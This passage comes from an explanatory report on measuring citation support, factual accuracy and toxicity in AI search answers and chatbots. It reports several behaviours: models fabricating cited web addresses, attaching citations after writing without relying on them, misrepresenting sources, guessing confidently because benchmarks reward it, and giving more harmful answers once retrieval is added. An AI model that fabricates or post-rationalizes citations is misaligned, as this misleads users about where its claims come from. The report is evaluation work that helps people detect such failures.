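*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger problem. The researchers put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums to ten search-enabled models and could fetch only 58.3% of the cited addresses. Of the citations they could evaluate, 30.6% misrepresented the source. The evaluated citations were about 60% of all those collected, so the share of all citations that misrepresented their source could in principle be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on the rest.

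Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the pages they couldn't fetch were mostly forums and question-and-answer sites. This reasoning makes sense for their separate measure of whether a source is suitable for the question, but not for accuracy, because a model can quote a forum post accurately.

Leaving out unreadable pages can also hide invented ones. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models fabricate between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cite, and audits overestimate reliability if they don't check for this. Suppose an evaluator can read 80 of 100 cited pages, and 64 of those support the claims they are cited for, which gives a support rate of 80%. If 10 of the 20 unreadable pages never existed, those citations are failures too, and the rate drops to 64 out of 90, or 71%.

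### Missed claims and missing citations

A claim that the splitter misses never gets a label. Two annotators compared 100 overviews with the claims that Xu and colleagues' model had extracted. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six. In the example printed in the paper, the overview lists ESPN among the channels showing the NFL draft, but no extracted claim mentions ESPN as a broadcaster.

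That scales up to about 19,000 unchecked facts across the whole audit. If sources support these as often as they support the checked facts, the 11.0% rate doesn't change, but the share of overviews with at least one fault goes up. If the model tended to miss awkwardly worded facts, and half of the missed facts had no support, the rate would be nearly 18%.

Citation precision excludes uncited claims, so a system can improve its score by citing sources only for its safest claims. Citation recall counts uncited claims as failures, even when the system found a page that supports them.

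In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The conversations included the search results each system had retrieved, so the researchers could check claims against both cited and uncited sources. They also ran 1,000 prompts through the companies' APIs. The citation immediately after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the system, and another citation in the same answer supported many of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by a search result that the answer never cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support anywhere.

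An outside evaluator who sees only the finished answer would treat the last two groups as the same, but their accuracy differs. A model judge scored the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's claims out of 5. Claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47, those supported only by an uncited result averaged 3.33, and those with no support averaged 2.84. Missing evidence is therefore a stronger warning sign than a missing citation, which mainly inconveniences the reader.

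### Partial support

When a source supports only part of a sentence, auditors who score whole sentences must decide how much credit to give. Splitting sentences into atomic claims avoids most of these cases.

The way partial support is counted can change the score considerably. In the part of the 2024 TREC evaluation where assessors worked from scratch, they found full support for 2,752 sentences, partial support for 1,652 and none for 2,338. The support score is 41% if partial support earns nothing, 53% if it earns half a point and 65% if it earns a full point. Upadhyay and colleagues kept the half-point rule for 2025.

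*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to judge whether each source, on its own, supports each statement, and records the results in a grid with a row for each statement and a column for each source. A statement passes if any single source supports it. The first sentence of the lawn answer would fail because its support comes from combining pages A and B, even though Liu and colleagues would give it full marks.

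### Citations added after writing

Some links may lead to pages the model didn't use to write the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations, which support the statement, from faithful ones, which the model relied on. In the alternative, called post-rationalization, the model writes a statement from what it learned in training and then cites a page that happens to agree. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

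The difference matters most when a page changes. If the garden centre corrects its herbicide advice, a system that based its answer on the page will correct the answer too, but one that added the citation afterwards may keep giving the old advice while linking to a page that now contradicts it.

None of the scores above can detect unfaithful citations. An evaluator who controls the retrieved pages can change a fact in one of them and check whether the answer changes to match, but people testing a public product usually can't do this.

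### Comparing audits of different answer engines

Estimates of how often sources fail to support claims can differ by a factor of three, even for the same product. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that sources failed to support 33% of claims when the AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews for the *New York Times*, compared with 11% in the audit by Xu and colleagues.

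The two audits' results probably differ partly because their judges saw different text. Many of Google's citations link to a particular passage. Oumi's judge read that passage with the page's title and address, while Xu and colleagues gave their judge the whole page, so only their audit would count support that appears two paragraphs further down. Webb acknowledges that nobody outside Google knows what text the model used.

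The questions differed as well. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions written to test language models. Search Engine Land reports that Google told the *Times* the study had "serious holes" and didn't reflect what people search for. Google's complaint about the questions is reasonable, though trending searches aren't typical either.

The two audits found surprisingly similar shares of fully supported overviews. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 42% had support for every claim. In Oumi's test, 39% were both correct and fully supported. Another 9% were incorrect but may also have been fully supported, so the total is between 39% and 48%. Length probably explains the similarity, since Oumi's overviews averaged 3 claims each and Xu and colleagues' averaged 13.

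Correctness can also improve while source support declines. Oumi compared overviews for 158 questions before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct overviews rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

Audits of other engines vary even more in what they count:

| Audit | Unit | What counts as support | Share that failed |
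|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Claims | Any readable page cited in the overview | 11% |
| Webb | Claims | The passages that Google's citations link to | 33% |
| Amani and colleagues | Claims | Any page cited or retrieved | At least 15% to 20% |
| Seo and colleagues | Citations | The cited page | 12% to 45%, depending on the model |
| Onweller and colleagues | Pairs of a sentence and a citation | The cited page | 23% to 61% for leading models |
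| Venkit and colleagues | Statements relevant to the question | Any single listed source | 13% to 98% for "deep research" modes |

A deep research mode runs many searches and writes a long report. The 98% of statements rated unsupported is the result for Perplexity's deep research mode, and it needs caution. The same audit rated 58% of that system's citations as accurate, which is hard to reconcile with almost none of its statements having support. The 98% covers only statements that a model judged relevant to the question, fewer than a quarter of the total. That model's decisions about support also correlated only moderately with human ones, at 0.62.

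A model's citations can become less accurate when it searches more. When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 make 2 calls to its search tools, 79% of its citations passed their fact check, compared with 17% when it could make up to 150 calls. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80% to 58%. The links nearly always worked and led to pages on the right topic, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed a problem. The researchers built these agents themselves, and companies' own research products may behave differently.

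The BBC and the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, audited AI answers to news questions and found serious sourcing problems in 31% and at least one significant issue of any kind in 45%, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, which EBU (2025) attributes largely to poor sourcing. These figures are shares of whole answers, so they don't give the share of claims that lack support.

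Comparisons within one audit are safer if every system gets the same questions and the same judge. Amani and colleagues used a different judge for each platform, a GPT model for ChatGPT and a Claude model for Claude, to avoid passing users' donated conversations between companies. This protects those users, but some of the apparent difference between platforms may come from the judges.

Ranking systems on support alone can also favour the wrong one. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in 12.3% of citations, compared with 42.3% for GPT-5. But 30.1% of Claude Haiku's citations were to kinds of source unsuitable for the question, such as a personal blog for a medical query, compared with 8.0% of GPT-5's.

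## Checking whether the answer is true, complete and current

A generated answer can match its sources perfectly and still be wrong, because the sources may be mistaken, outdated or incomplete. An evaluator therefore needs an outside standard to check the answer against. Most studies use either short factual questions with one agreed answer, or rubrics in which experts list what a good answer should and should not contain.

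### Short questions with one agreed answer

OpenAI's SimpleQA, which Oumi used to test AI Overviews for the *New York Times*, contains just over 4,000 such questions. As Webb explains, software entered each question into Google and took a screenshot of the overview. GPT-5 then compared the overview's text with the reference answer. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*.

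GPT-5 checked only whether the overview answered the question, so an overview that gave the right year for a treaty would count as "correct" even if it also gave two false details about the treaty.

The 91% figure from February also rests on only 1,609 questions, about two-fifths of SimpleQA. Oumi's software retried when no overview appeared, and it kept only questions whose overviews linked to specific passages it could find. If the excluded questions were harder, Google's score on the whole of SimpleQA would be lower.

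Google objected that SimpleQA's questions were unrealistic and that some of its reference answers are wrong. If 3% of the references were wrong, a perfect system would score only about 97%. Google prefers its own fact-checked version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about 3 points of each other, so bad references could explain perhaps a third of the 9% error rate.

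The complaint about unrealistic questions matters more when people extrapolate to all searches. Search Engine Land notes that Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year and concludes that tens of millions of answers every hour may be wrong. At about 570 million searches an hour, a 9% error rate would mean 51 million wrong answers, but only if every search produced an overview. If 13.7% of searches did, as in the audit of trending searches, the figure would be about 7 million. That still assumes that everyday questions are as hard as SimpleQA's.

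These results also predate Google's merger of AI Overviews with AI Mode, so they may not describe the current product. Google's FACTS Leaderboard also tests factual accuracy. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated summary from Hacks/Hackers, reports that the best models got about a third of the facts wrong on this test, though search tools helped.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

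Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is only 10% sure of an answer scores higher on average by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring is a large part of why models still state falsehoods confidently, because developers train and select models to do well on such tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

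Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t* and tell the model about it in the question. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*). If the model has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score from answering is:

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the threshold. With *t* = 2/3, a wrong answer costs 2 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points from answering, while one that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and should abstain. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 beside a threshold of 75%. This is a slip, since the formula gives 3.)

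The rule can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented systems, each answering 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score with *t* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| System B | 62 | 8 | 30 | 62% | 62 − 16 = 46 |

System A scores higher only if the penalty is below 8/22 of a point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 27%. Most people would want a higher threshold for advice about medicines.

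Web search doesn't remove a model's incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a test counts only right answers, a model whose search finds nothing useful still scores better by guessing.

Evaluators have to adapt the rule for search products. They can add the threshold to a question for a chatbot, but adding it to a Google search would probably change which pages Google retrieves. Products also abstain in different ways, such as by showing no overview, returning a list of links or telling the user to ask a doctor. The simplest solution is to publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and let readers apply whatever penalty suits their purpose. An answer that hedges ("probably 1987") doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, so evaluators need to decide how to count hedges before scoring begins.

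The penalty is also the same for every wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues say that it might ideally reflect the likely harm, but they consider this impractical for general benchmarks because the harm depends on the application and the user. Somebody testing a single product can set the penalty to suit its use. A threshold of 90%, with a penalty of 9, seems reasonable for drug doses, while 50% seems enough for film trivia.

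### What physicians' rubrics found

Some questions, such as whether to call a doctor after a child bumps her head, have no one-line reference answer. For these, experts can write a rubric that awards points for useful content and deducts them for mistakes.

The health audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, is the fullest test of this kind on a search product. Researchers at Northwestern University entered 3,611 health questions into Google between 16 and 18 September 2026, and Google showed an overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with rubrics written by physicians. For example, an answer earns 7 points on one rubric for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 on another for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. GPT-4.1 checked the overviews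 against 41,180 criteria, about 30% of which described content to avoid. An overview's score is the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned.

| Measure | Overviews tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 3,474 | 38.2% of points |
| Accuracy | 3,016 | 54.2% of points |
| Completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% of points |
| Accuracy and completeness together | 3,460 | 39.3% of points |
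| Contained a specific error that physicians had anticipated | 2,065 | 22.2% of overviews |
| Met the general criterion "no factually incorrect information" | 861 | 93.4% of overviews |
| Sent the user to care with appropriate urgency in an emergency | 413 | 94.9% of overviews |

The overviews lost 46 of 100 accuracy points, but 89% of that loss was for correct information they left out. Only 11%, or roughly 5 points, was for errors they stated. HealthBench's "accuracy" is partly a measure of omissions, so the score does not mean that 46% of the content was false. An evaluator who wants the rate of false claims has to count them separately.

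The specific errors are more worrying. In one case, the error to avoid was checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The 22.2% rate covers only questions for which a physician had named an error to avoid. If none of the other overviews contained such an error, the rate across all 3,474 would be about 13%, but nobody tested the others for one.

General accuracy checks miss many of these errors. Of the overviews that met the criterion "no factually incorrect information", 28% still made a mistake that a physician had named. Some of these mistakes may be bad advice rather than false statements, but a judge told which mistake to look for seems much more likely to find it.

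Total scores can hide dangerous advice. Suppose a rubric has 20 points. An overview that earns 12 points and loses 8 for the warfarin advice scores 20%, while a harmless but incomplete overview that earns 3 points scores 15%. The more dangerous answer ranks higher, so evaluators need to count serious errors separately.

### How much should an answer include?

The low completeness score is partly due to length. The overviews averaged 283 words, and the physicians had written their criteria for somewhat longer chatbot responses. Longer overviews tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.14. The average rubric listed about eight things to include, which should fit in 283 words.

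Some criteria suit a chatbot better than a search engine. Physicians sometimes wanted the system to ask for missing details, which an overview has little opportunity to do. For each of 1,445 HealthBench conversations with several turns, the researchers also joined the user's messages into a single search, though few people search like that. However, when they kept only the single messages of 44 words or fewer, the combined score for accuracy and completeness was almost the same, at 39.6%.

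Leaving out advice to go to hospital from an overview for someone with chest pain is far worse than leaving out a tip about diet. The most serious kind of omission was fairly uncommon, occurring in about 21 of the 413 emergency questions. An evaluator can ask experts to mark a few items on each rubric as essential, then report both the total score and the share of answers that omit any essential item.

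Election studies have also found omissions worth counting. In research by the States United Democracy Center (2026), AI platforms directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. An answer without that link may be entirely true, but it leaves a voter with no easy way to check whether a deadline has changed.

### Outdated facts

A cited page may support a claim that is no longer true. Many claims about elections become outdated because, as ISD notes, voting rules vary by state and often by county, and can change between elections.

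The largest recent test is by Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American non-profit. IFPG had analyzed 151,872 answers from seven AI products by late October 2026, according to Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. According to NPR's account of the October data, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers to questions about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to the polls on the wrong day. Publishing both figures is good practice because the smaller one is a closer measure of harm to voters.

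Error rates varied widely around this average. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the seven products answered equal numbers of questions, the other four had an average error rate of only about 7%. OpenAI and Anthropic dispute parts of the findings.

In one of the examples, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. If an evaluator only labels that answer "wrong", the developer can't tell whether Claude used an old page or made up the dates. An evaluator who keeps a dated history of each correct answer can label a response "outdated" when it matches an earlier entry. After a correct answer changes, they can also ask the question every day to measure how long the system takes to give the new answer. As a control, they can ask questions whose answers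 haven't changed, to measure how often the system is wrong for other reasons.

### Disputed questions

People dispute some claims that the evidence has settled. In its August 2026 brief on elections, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots on false claims, including those of rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. The study ran from February to August, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). The researchers posed as sympathizers with the conspiracy theories and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed, but every chatbot disputed every theory.

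According to passages quoted by Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, one in three of these answers had a factual error, one in three had broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these problems. The chatbots were still always right on the most important question, whether the conspiracy theory was true, so the one-in-three error rate is not evidence that they spread election conspiracy theories. However, Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the brief, acknowledges that a user looking for reasons to distrust the correction could find them in the smaller errors.

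These were also theories that fact-checkers have been debunking for years. A chatbot might do worse with a new rumour, although Norden expects most new ones to repeat old themes.

When experts disagree, there may be no single right answer to compare with. The health audit's accuracy criteria sensibly reward hedging when the evidence is uncertain. An evaluator can also ask several experts to answer independently and check whether the system's answer conveys the range of their views.

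Other questions depend on values. In NPR's own test, four of the five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for. The names and offices on such a list can be checked for accuracy, but the recommendation isn't a factual claim, so judging it requires a separate rule about when a system should take sides. Combining these judgments in one score hides why answers failed. Bloomberg Government reports that 90% of chatbots' election answers in the Forum AI study failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while about 36% contained a factual error. More than half of all answers therefore failed without a factual error, and people are much more likely to disagree about whether an answer is biased than about the date of a primary.

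Official sources don't always resolve disputes. Norden says many of the broken links in the Brennan study led to government pages that the Trump administration had removed. He also worries about what chatbots will do if agencies they have relied on start publishing false information. Evaluators who treat government websites as the truth face the same problems, so they should keep dated copies of the pages and use more than one source for contested facts.

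### Does support predict truth?

The health audit's corrected support rate, 56.7%, covers only statements with a checkable citation. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. If these count as failures, about 40% of factual statements were supported by a page cited for them.

The audit found no relationship between an overview's support rate and its combined score for accuracy and completeness (correlation 0.01). The researchers suggest three explanations. The cited pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus, so following them closely doesn't make an overview more accurate. Gemini may rely mostly on what it learned in training. Or it may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree. The audit did not compare Gemini's answers with and without retrieval, which would help to separate these explanations.

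The two measures may also be too different and too noisy to show a relationship. Most points were lost for omissions, such as a missing warning, which have no citation to check. Each overview had only about four statements that the classifier could score, so one wrong verdict could move its support rate by about 25 percentage points. The correlation was small and positive (0.06) among the shorter questions.

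The researchers also found that overviews without citations scored about as well as those with citations (40.4% and 39.2%). But Google left out citations more often on high-risk questions, where overviews tended to score higher because these questions included the emergencies that overviews handled well. Overviews without citations may therefore have been worse than those with citations on comparable questions.

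Other studies suggest that support and truth are loosely related. In Oumi's test, sources supported about 68% of the claims in correct overviews and about half of those in incorrect ones. The overviews averaged only three claims, so an unsupported main claim could account for most of that difference. A rough calculation from the Brennan Center's rounded figures suggests that about half of the responses with a factual error also had a bad citation, compared with about a quarter of the others. In the donated chatbot conversations discussed earlier, claims with no support anywhere were also less accurate.

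The type of source seems to be an even weaker sign of accuracy. In the *Times* test, Facebook was a source for 5% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. In the health audit, scores rose slightly with one measure of source credibility and fell slightly with another. An unsupported claim is therefore worth checking, but a support rate can't be used as an accuracy rate.

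### Why so few health statements had support

The audit of trending searches found support for 89% of claims, compared with 56.7% in the health audit. The health researchers point out that their questions were harder and that they used a different judge. Both probably contributed, but difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. Before correction, support fell only from 52.2% for the simplest health questions to 46.3% for the most complex. The subject doesn't explain the gap either, since health was the best-supported topic in the trending-search audit.

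The rule for matching claims to citations is a more likely cause. The health audit accepted only the pages Google cited for each statement, while the other audit accepted any page cited anywhere in the overview. The donated conversations suggest this choice can change the result a great deal.

The audits also looked at different content. Health overviews contain a lot of advice, but the trending-search audit instructed its model to leave advice out. The health researchers' example of an unsupported statement is an instruction to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which the trending-search audit would probably not have checked.

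One difference works in the opposite direction. When the readable pages did not support a statement and another cited page was unreadable, the health audit set the statement aside, as it did with 10.9% of all statements. The trending-search audit generally counted such claims as unsupported. This stricter method makes the gap between the two audits even harder to explain by the quality of the overviews alone.

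Oumi's 67% is closer to the health audit's figure, perhaps because the two audits used related judges. The health researchers describe the judges as the same classifier, but Webb says Oumi used HallOumi++, an unreleased successor. Running both audits' methods on a few hundred of the same overviews would show how much of the gap comes from measurement.

### The missing baseline

These error rates don't show whether people would be better informed without generative search. A voter who doesn't ask a chatbot may read an old blog post, ask a neighbour or not bother to find out. Norden notes that people doing "their own research" through social media and ordinary searches could often find material that confirmed what they wanted to believe. A chatbot with an error in a third of its answers could still inform them better.

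The health audit provides a partial baseline. It compares the pages cited by each overview with the top five ordinary results for the same question. The overviews cited only 44.4% of those results, and relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on hospitals such as the Cleveland Clinic. The ordinary results scored better on four of six measures of credibility, though the differences were small. But the researchers graded only the overviews against the physicians' rubrics, so the ordinary results have no comparable score.

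This weakens the audit's recommendation that Google disable overviews for questions that are too complex or risky. The advice makes sense only if what people would use instead is better. Overviews also did best on the high-risk questions, earning 52.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 26.7% on low-risk ones. Without credit for referring people to care, the scores fall to 35.9% and 22.5%.

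A fair baseline is hard to build. The full text of five web pages would probably meet more of the criteria than a 283-word overview, but few people read five pages. The short extracts under the links would meet very few. A better test would give people a question and a few minutes with ordinary search, then grade what they write against the same rubric. Physicians could provide a human baseline by answering the medical questions in about 280 words without seeing the rubric, and local election offices could do the same for voters' questions.

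Some studies include ordinary search. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, and put them to both chatbots and the largest search engines. This allows a direct comparison between the two, though only for propaganda.

Studies without a baseline are still useful for finding faults. If an assistant gives the wrong registration deadline, its developer should fix the mistake even if a search engine would have made it too. But deciding whether to offer generated answers at all requires a baseline.

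## Measuring toxic output

An answer can be accurate, complete and well sourced and still be abusive, so toxicity needs its own measurement. Evaluators usually begin with software that scores every answer, because people might have to read thousands of answers to find an abusive one.

### Scores and thresholds

A toxicity classifier is trained on texts that people have labelled, then gives each new text a score, typically between 0 and 1. Jigsaw normalised Perspective API's scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, so a score reflects the model's confidence that a text is toxic under that assumption. Hartmann and colleagues explain that a Perspective score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of people would find the text toxic, or that the text is worse than one scoring 0.6.

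Search answers differ greatly from that dataset. Even if a score of 0.7 did mean a 70% chance of toxicity in a dataset where half the texts are toxic, the same score would mean a chance of only about 1 in 4,300 where one answer in 10,000 is toxic.

To count toxic answers, the evaluator picks a threshold and treats every score at or above it as toxic. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless text. Here are some invented scores for three questions, each asked five times:

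| Question | Scores of the five answers | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 |

One of the 15 answers (7%) counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5, and four (27%) do at 0.4. Evaluators should therefore choose the threshold before they see the results, using human-labelled answers from the system they are testing.

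RealToxicityPrompts, the 2020 test set by Gehman and others, popularised two ways of summarising such scores. In its tests, language models wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, which was the beginning of a sentence. Expected maximum toxicity is the average of each prompt's highest score, which in the table is (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3, or 0.5. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more, which in the table is one in three.

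Both summaries describe the worst of many attempts, so they increase when the evaluator collects more continuations. They help show whether a model can produce abuse, but not how often people will see it. With 25 continuations per prompt, a toxicity probability of 40% could mean that as few as 1.6% of all continuations were toxic (one for each affected prompt) or as many as 40% (all 25). Someone using a search engine normally sees one answer per query, so the share of toxic answers is a better measure of exposure.

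### What evaluators can use in 2026

Perspective API still works but will shut down at the end of December 2026, so it makes little sense to build a new evaluation on it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* set February 2026 as the last month for access requests and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can use to compare a replacement with the original.

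The main alternatives return different things:

| Instrument | What it returns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Toxicity scores, in seven languages | It learned from Jigsaw's datasets, and scores profanity as toxic whatever the intent |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Results for 13 fixed categories | OpenAI can change the model without changing its name |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | "Safe" or "unsafe" | The verdict depends on a written policy, which users may not record |
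| ShieldGemma (Google) | A probability for each of four policies | The same, and the user must also choose a threshold |
| WildGuard (Allen AI) | Whether an answer is harmful, and whether it is a refusal | Its categories include misinformation and malicious uses as well as harmful language |
| A general language model | Whatever the instructions request | It may refuse to judge the worst text |

The measured rate of unsafe answers depends on which of these instruments is used. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard on the same answers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard but 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs. Among answers to questions about hate speech, Llama Guard flagged 15.5%, ShieldGemma 16.5% and WildGuard 25.0%. Switching from Llama Guard to WildGuard would therefore raise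 the measured rate on that topic by about 60%, even if the system being tested stayed the same.

An advantage of a general language model is that it can apply the evaluator's own rule. That rule needs to give different labels to cases the evaluator may later want to count separately. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a slur that members of a group have reclaimed and the same slur used with hostility. If the instructions put both under "profanity", the evaluator can't separate them afterwards.

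A model used to judge toxicity may also refuse to classify the text. *EUREKA* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asked models to classify statements about demographic groups as toxic or neutral. Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Claude models often refused, and had low accuracy on the toxic statements. Those models are now old, but evaluators should still count refusals, because discarding them could remove the most abusive answers from the results.

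Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers that researchers can download and keep in a fixed version. They found no classifier with both a clearly stated scope and reproducible versions.

### Does retrieval make a model less safe?

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether models are safer when they write from reputable pages than when they answer from memory. Eleven models answered 5,592 harmful questions, once from memory and once from five Wikipedia paragraphs, and Llama Guard 2 rated the answers for safety.

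Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful paragraphs were seldom the cause, since 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer to the question, and 82% of Llama's unsafe answers came from those safe sets. The model sometimes used harmless information for a harmful purpose and sometimes added dangerous details from its training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust, and its rate stayed below or close to 1%.

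Letting a model decide when to search can reduce the effect. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, compared models answering alone, models given retrieved text automatically, and search agents that could write their own queries or not search at all. These are the shares of harmful answers to 313 harmful requests:

| Model | Alone | Given retrieved text | As a search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
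| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo 8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

When used as agents, the largest Qwen model stayed about as safe as it was alone, while the Mistral model became roughly six times as likely to give a harmful answer. Removing unsafe documents from the search results made little difference, but further training on both safety and usefulness greatly reduced the rate of harmful answers.

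Both of those studies searched Wikipedia. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) also used live web search. On one set of questions designed to elicit bias, Llama 3.2 refused 80% without search, 50% with Wikipedia and about 45% with the web. GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell less, from 91% to 84% with Wikipedia and to between 70% and 79% with the web. Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more abuse, since a model can respond to a prejudiced question by correcting it. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) scored harmfulness directly and found that even web pages warning against a harmful act increased compliance with requests for it, by 25% on average.

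The newest of these experiments only partly supports the idea that safe documents cause unsafe answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Every model was least safe when the documents included the answer. When the documents were on the same topic but lacked the answer, three models were about as safe as with no documents, or safer, Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and only Qwen 2.5 7B was clearly less safe. Random documents gave the safest results, so the longer prompt doesn't seem to be the cause.

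The disagreement with An and colleagues may be due to the different models and questions. Their judges may also have missed useful detail in some of the paragraphs classed as safe.

These five studies provide limited evidence about toxicity in search. The experiments begin with requests that a system should refuse or handle carefully, and they mostly count dangerous instructions together with abuse. Only 33 of the 346 questions in *RAG-Safety-Bench* concern hate speech or hate crimes. None of the studies measures how often ordinary users of a commercial search product see an insult. The studies still give a good reason to test the whole system, because a model that is safe alone may not be safe with retrieval.

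An evaluator who controls the retrieved pages can adapt the four-condition design to find out where an insult came from. The evaluator asks the system the same question with no pages, with a forum page that contains the insult, with the same page after removing the insult, and with an unrelated page. If the insult appears only with the original forum page, the system is probably copying it. If it also appears with the edited page, filtering abusive sentences out of the sources will not be enough. Each condition needs several runs because answers vary by chance. Outside evaluators can only search their saved copies of the cited pages for the same wording, which will miss paraphrases.

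### Finding one toxic answer in 10,000

If toxic answers are rare, even an apparently excellent judge will be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Consider a million answers, of which 100 are toxic, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not toxic | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

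Fewer than 1% of the flagged answers are toxic. The judge flags 1.0% of all answers, about a hundred times the true toxicity rate of 0.01%. This raw rate is also nearly useless for detecting change, because doubling the number of toxic answers to 200 would raise the number of flags by less than 1%, from 10,089 to 10,178.

Running a second judge on the flagged answers helps only if the two make different mistakes. If the two judges had the same accuracy and made independent errors, the second would leave 81 toxic answers and 100 false alarms. In practice, both may flag the same harmless mention of a minority, so more false alarms will remain. People could instead read all 10,089 flagged answers. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 84 hours and find 90 of the 100 toxic answers, but it would not show how many the first judge had missed.

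If an evaluator reads a random sample of *n* answers and finds nothing toxic, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*, as given earlier for zero errors. This limit, known as the rule of three, comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of finding nothing toxic among *n* independent answers when the true rate is *p*, to 5%. After 10,000 clean answers, the rate could still plausibly be 3 in 10,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean answers, or 250 hours of reading at the same speed.

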